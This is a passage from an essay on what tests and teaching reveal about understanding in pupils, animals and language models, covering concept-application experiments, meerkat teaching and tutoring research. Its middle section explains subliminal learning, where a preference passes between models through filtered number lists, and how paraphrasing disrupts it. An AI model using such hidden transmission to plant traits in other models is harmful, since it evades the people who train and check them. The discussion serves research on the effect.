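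The incoherence result is harder to explain away, at least for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also raises a problem for the formal framework, which treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that gives one value for each string. GPT-4o offered "soft" to complete the rhyme and then denied that it rhymed. A model like this has no single interpretation of the concept, right or wrong. It may use one interpretation of rhyme when it writes and another when it judges.

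### Newer models

In the 2025 study, models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were much less incoherent, but reasoning did not clearly help them apply the definitions. DeepSeek-R1 was somewhat better than DeepSeek-V3 at classifying, about the same at generating, and worse at editing, where it got 52% wrong and DeepSeek-V3 got 36% wrong.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) adapted the experiment for five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. To define the rule, a model had to write a program that carried it out. It also had to judge whether five pairs followed the rule, make a new pair,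 repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first grid.

On 400 public puzzles, the three models named above solved 84–89% in the usual way. Each of the five models passed all five of the other tests on between 21% and 58% of the puzzles. Combining five tests explains some of that drop, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. But Beger and colleagues also took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and gave it ten new versions of each. It failed at least one version of 15 of the 20 puzzles.

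They also looked at mistakes that models made on a puzzle after writing a correct program for it. About 79% of these mistakes contradicted the model's own program. A high figure is expected, because any wrong answer contradicts a program that is right in every case. The other 21% presumably come from programs that passed the checks but followed a slightly different rule. The result still shows that models can write down a rule correctly and then break it, which is the main claim of the 2025 paper.

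The models did far worse on 50 new puzzles, where none passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. They were especially bad at rejecting wrong pairs that people had made by mistake or as deliberate traps. GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of these and the others between 60% and 71%. Members of the research team checked that each puzzle was solvable, but the team again did not measure how well people do on all the tests.

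These results don't show whether the original rates have fallen. Defining a concept was the easy part in 2025, because a model could repeat a definition that appeared many times in its training data. Writing a program for an unfamiliar rule was among the hardest parts of the new experiment, and the researchers mostly gave the models little time to reason.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating (2026)* provides some evidence of progress on a related gap, between recognising acceptable answers and listing them all. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging answers in one kind of task. Claude scored 0.08 lower at listing them, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower. In numerical tasks, GPT-5.1 had nearly no gap and Claude had a gap of 0.14. Both had a large gap in tasks involving computer code. Because the gap can narrow in one subject and stay wide in another,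 there is reason not to guess how newer models would do on the 32 concepts.

### Validating a test for a new kind of learner

If a future model defined all 32 concepts correctly and never misapplied them, its definitions would be a good guide to its other abilities. But researchers would know this only because they had tested those abilities too. The argument about keystone sets therefore does not depend on high failure rates. Whether a question reveals understanding depends on which mistakes a learner might make, and researchers have to find out what those are for each new kind of learner.

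Researchers can test how well a short test predicts learners' use of a concept by giving the same learners both the test and a wide range of tasks that use the concept. If a model's definitions predict its performance in game theory but not in poetry, researchers can rely on those definitions as a test in game theory. They may need to repeat the check for a new model, since different training can produce different mistakes.

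A test can also fail someone who understands the concept. A person deaf from birth could know what a rhyme is and still misjudge whether two written words rhyme. Language models, which usually receive text as chunks of letters rather than sounds, may have a similar difficulty with rhymes and syllables. That would not explain GPT-4o's choice of "soft", because it correctly identified the words as not rhyming. But before concluding from a badly formed haiku that a model doesn't grasp what a haiku is, an examiner should check whether it can count syllables in ordinary prose.

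## Whether teaching a behaviour shows understanding of it

In the opening chapter of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle suggests that the sign of knowing something is, in general, being able to teach it, which takes more than a correct definition. He compares ordinary workmen with master craftsmen. Workmen know that a method works, but masters also know why, and he thinks only masters can teach. He likens the workmen to fire, which burns without knowing what it does, except that workmen act from habit. He doesn't say that masters do the job better, and he admits that people with experience often succeed where people with only a theory fail.

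Amir, who adds the digits without knowing why, is a workman in this sense, and Tess, who can prove the test, is a master. A modern, informal version of the idea is that if you understand something, you could work it out again after forgetting it, and you could lead someone else to it. Tess could probably work out the test for 11 again by starting from the powers of ten. Leading someone else to it is harder, because she also has to find out what that person is thinking.

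### What teaching requires beyond description

Suppose a pupil, Ben, has learnt the digit tests for 3 and 9 and assumes that 6 works the same way. He says that 15 is divisible by 6 because 1 + 5 = 6. Dina can state the test for 3 perfectly, but Ben already knows it, so repeating it to him would not correct his mistake.

To help him, Tess needs an example that reveals his mistake. If she asks about 24, he will say yes and be right, but only because 2 + 4 is 6. If she asks about 15, his answer will show her what he is doing. She might then ask him to share 15 sweets equally among six children. If he sees that he is wrong but not why, she can explain that every ten, hundred and thousand leaves 1 over when divided by 3 but 4 over when divided by 6, so adding the digits no longer counts the leftovers correctly. If he doesn't follow that, she can point out that multiples of 6 are even and 15 is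 not.

Amir could do almost none of this. Ben's test for 6 looks just like Amir's own test for 3, and Amir has no other way to check it.

But Amir might manage with a good teacher's guide. If it included the instruction "when a pupil adds the digits to test for 6, ask about 15 sweets", he could follow it and Ben might learn. He would be stuck only when a pupil made a mistake the guide didn't cover. Failing to teach a concept is also weak evidence of not understanding it. Wittgenstein's teacher understands "+2" as well as anyone but cannot correct a pupil who writes 1004 after 1000.

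### Meerkats and ants

Animals provide better evidence that a teacher need not understand much. In 1992 the biologists Tim Caro and Marc Hauser proposed a definition of teaching that does not require anyone to guess at an animal's intentions. Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Lessons from animal teaching*, adopt it with one reservation, about behaviour such as feeding the young, which may have evolved for another purpose. According to Caro and Hauser, an animal teaches if

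- it changes its behaviour only when an inexperienced observer is present,
- it pays a cost for this, or at least gains nothing straight away, and
- the observer learns something sooner or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or something it would not have learnt at all.

Thornton and McAuliffe (2006), in *Teaching in Wild Meerkats*, showed that meerkats teach their pups to handle prey. An adult normally eats what it catches at once, but when the group has young pups, the adult first kills or disables the prey, often removing a scorpion's sting, and takes it to a begging pup. As the pups grow, adults bring them more live and intact prey. This takes time, and the prey sometimes escapes, but the pups learn from the practice. Pups that the researchers gave extra practice with live, stingless scorpions later handled scorpions better than siblings that had received dead ones.

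Adult meerkats respond mostly to a pup's begging call, which changes with age, rather than to how skilful the pup is. When the researchers played recordings of older pups to groups with young ones, the adults brought live prey that the pups could not yet handle. When they played young pups' calls to groups with older pups, the adults brought more dead prey. Thornton, quoted in Discover Wildlife's *Can animals teach?*, says the point is that "meerkats teach, despite not being clever".

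Some ants also meet most of the definition. An ant that has found food leads a nest-mate there, and runs on quickly only after the follower taps it with its antennae. The leader takes about four times as long to reach the food as it would alone. Hoppitt and colleagues point out that carrying the nest-mate would be more efficient. Ants sometimes do this, but the passenger travels upside down and facing backwards, so it almost certainly doesn't learn the route. By contrast, they found no good evidence of teaching in chimpanzees. They argue that teaching is a form of altruism, which evolves where the benefit of helping relatives to learn outweighs the disadvantage to the teacher. If so, we can infer little about a species' intelligence from its failure to teach.

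Some psychologists reply that this isn't teaching in the human sense, which they think requires an intention to instruct or some idea of what the pupil believes. Kline, an anthropologist, attributes such disputes to deep theoretical differences between fields. Counting only instruction that responds to a learner's mistakes would exclude the meerkats' response to calls, but adults also nudge prey that a pup ignores, fetch prey that escapes, and disable it further if the pup struggles, and these would still count. Meerkats and people differ more clearly in how much they can teach. Scientific American's *Is Pedagogy Specific to Humans?* observes that meerkats give this kind of instruction only in eating scorpions, whereas people can teach almost anything.

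### Tutors who recite

People often teach without using much understanding either. In 2007 the psychologists Rod Roscoe and Michelene Chi reviewed research on students who tutor other students. They distinguished *knowledge-telling*, in which tutors pass on what they have read or remember, from *knowledge-building*, in which they connect ideas, work out what the text leaves unsaid and notice what they do not understand. Even trained tutors tended to stick to telling. An examiner who watched Dina tutor this way for an hour would learn little more about her understanding than she had from Dina's statement of the test, unless a pupil asked a question that the textbook does not answer.

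Tutoring can also help the tutor understand. In an experiment published by John Nestojko and colleagues in 2014, some students expected to teach a passage and others expected a test on it. All the students then took the test without teaching. Those who had expected to teach remembered more, especially the main points. A year earlier, Logan Fiorella and Richard Mayer had found that preparing to teach a lesson on the Doppler effect improved students' understanding in the short term. After a week, the benefit was clear only for students who had gone on to teach the lesson in a recorded lecture.

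This complicates Aristotle's sign. Suppose Amir has to teach Ben the digit test tomorrow and spends the evening working out why it works. His lesson may be excellent, but it will show that he understands the test by then, not that he understood it when he was just adding digits. An examiner who wants to know whether he understood it earlier has to question him before telling him that he will be teaching.

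### A preference passed on through numbers

Language models can pass on a behaviour without any instruction. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A researcher tells one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains anything other than numbers. The researcher then fine-tunes a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists and asks it for its favourite animal.

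Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, did this with a Qwen model and 10,000 answers for each animal. When training and testing used the same opening instructions, which began "You are Qwen", the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When the researchers tested that student without the instructions, the share was only 12.9%.

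The trait cannot be learnt by reading the lists. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that Cloud and colleagues asked other models to judge the lists and also put the lists in a model's prompt, and neither method revealed the trait. The student picks it up only when training changes its weights.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the weights that the two models share at the start. The simplest case takes only a few steps. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + *d*, where *d* is a small change that gives it the preference. On the number lists, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

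s = ηJᵀJd,

where η is a small positive number. To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply it by *d*:

s · d = η|Jd|² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, and it brings the student closer whenever their outputs on the lists differ. The same weights also affect the student's answers about animals, which helps explain how it could come to favour wolves, though it doesn't guarantee that it will. The argument assumes that the two models start with similar weights, which may explain why Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from different ones.

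The numbers might still carry some meaning. For example, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the transfer depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it, but the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. They infer that the transfer relies mainly on accidental connections that the teacher and student share. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the noise might also have made the student easier to change.

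Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared starting weights help a great deal but are not essential. They ran thousands of trials on small models, mostly with 160 million parameters. Each trial compared a student with control students trained on numbers from a model with no special preference. The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than that of every control, and the typical size of the increase in those cases.

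| Teacher and student | Trials in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

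Even the smaller percentages are well above chance. When both the weights and the order were different, 5,010 students beat every control, whereas chance would rarely have produced more than 586. But the increases were usually tiny, and the largest often came after so much training that the student's ordinary use of language got worse.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, matching only how often each number had come first in the teacher's answers. The Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference they got from the real lists, though OLMo students acquired only 5–36%. Nief and colleagues saw the effect when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small adapter, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues got it in a small model while training all the weights, which counts against the claim in the title of Nief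 and colleagues' paper.

In all of this, the teacher only transmits a behaviour. It does not choose examples for the student, receive its answers or check whether it has learnt anything. It does less than the ant, which waits for its follower. A student model's acquired preference for wolves is therefore no evidence that its teacher understands what a wolf is.

### Testing a description on a learner

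An experimenter can also pass on a description of a behaviour and check whether it produces that behaviour. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, gave the model Gemma 3 4B a new word and changed nothing else about it. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers adjusted the new word's list until requests for "a ~concept answer" produced answers like their examples, such as single-sentence answers. They then asked Gemma what the word meant and replaced the word in a request with Gemma's description. If the description is good, it should change Gemma's answers in the same way as the word.

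The table shows how far each version moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the behaviour in the examples, where 100% means all the way.

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering the user | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Using the word "like" often | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Giving wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
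| Average of all seven behaviours | 92% | 83% | 25% |

This is a stricter test than asking whether a description sounds right, but Gemma didn't produce the long descriptions alone. It answered a twelve-part questionnaire about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into one instruction. Gemini may sometimes have drawn on the style of Gemma's answers rather than their content, as Hewitt and colleagues suspect happened with "like".

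A description can also produce the intended behaviour without describing it accurately. The description for wrong answers consisted of instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters, cut answers short and make spelling mistakes. With these instructions, Gemma's answers scored as even more wrong than the examples, but an instruction to write gibberish is a poor account of how to answer incorrectly.

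In an early trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the new word that produced single-sentence answers. Although the synonym looked wrong, asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, adds that "lack" captured the terse tone of the trained answers better than asking for a single sentence did. The word works on two models, but a person asked for "a lack answer" would not know what to do. A word that changes a learner's behaviour may therefore be more like the number lists than like an explanation.

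### Models that teach weaker models

An earlier experiment came closer to teaching, because the teacher had to take account of its student. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, used models that are now very old. The teacher could explain only some of the questions in a test, so it had to choose those where an explanation would help most. It was shown a few examples of how the student answered with and without help. For each new question, it estimated how confident the student would be in the correct answer with and without an explanation, and it explained the questions where its help would raise that confidence most.

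The student got 63% of questions right when the teacher explained every one, but 71% when the teacher explained only the 40% where explaining seemed most likely to help, because some explanations did harm. The teacher used the correct answers to choose these questions, and choosing helped much less when it had to rely on its own answers. When the teacher instead explained the questions where its explanations would do the most damage, the student did no better than guessing.

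Saha and colleagues tested separately whether the student learnt anything it could use later. A teacher with 65 billion parameters explained ten questions, two at a time, to a student with 7 billion, and the student's score on *other* questions rose from 55% to 61.6%. Examples with answers but no explanations raised it to 59%, so the explanations themselves added only 2.6 points. They also tried to fit the explanations to the student by showing the teacher explanations that had corrected that student's mistakes in the past. This raised scores by up to 2.4 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.09).

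Their teacher could predict where a student would go wrong, but it did not have to find out why. It also had no chance to try another explanation after seeing one fail.

### A demanding test of teaching

Those missing parts suggest a better test. Ben could have two classmates who also misjudge divisibility by 6. Ola accepts any number that ends in 6, and Sam accepts any number divisible by 2 or by 3, although a multiple of 6 must be divisible by both. Asking about 66 would not help the teacher tell the three pupils' mistakes apart, because they would all correctly say yes. Asking about 15 and 16 would, because Ben accepts only 15, Ola accepts only 16 and Sam accepts both. The examiner can therefore start marking the teacher's choice of questions before the teacher has explained anything.

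If the teacher is a language model, its training text probably includes lessons on divisibility that cover the usual mistakes and how to correct them, which makes it like Amir with his guide. Experimenters should instead invent a rule and let the model learn it from labelled examples. The model's pupils could be people, or models from another family that the experimenters have fine-tuned on different wrong rules. The teacher should not know which wrong rule each pupil has.

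The lesson should also have to work through its meaning. To ensure this, someone else could reword it before it reaches the pupil and swap its examples for others that make the same point, such as 33 for 15. Hadley and Gultepe cite evidence that paraphrasing destroys a subliminal signal. The word "lack" might well stop working if it were replaced with "shortage", but Tess's explanation of why 6 is different would still work after rewording.

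To find out whether the teacher is responding to each pupil, the examiner could give Ben's lesson to Ola. If it helps her as much as her own lesson would have, the teacher may have given a good general lecture, but it has not shown that it diagnosed anything. Another group of pupils should get only examples with answers, as in Saha and colleagues' experiment. In some lessons the pupil should also say that the first explanation made no sense, so the examiner can see whether the teacher finds a different one or repeats the first. Afterwards, every pupil should answer new questions for which the old rule and the correct one give different answers.

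A teacher who did well at all of this would have to recognise counterexamples, tell similar rules apart and give more than one reason for the same conclusion, so success would be strong evidence that the teacher grasped the rule. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a mathematician who understands divisibility may still be unable to help Ben if she knows little about how ten-year-olds think. The examiner could check whether she understands it by telling her what Ben is doing wrong and then asking her for a number that would show him his mistake.
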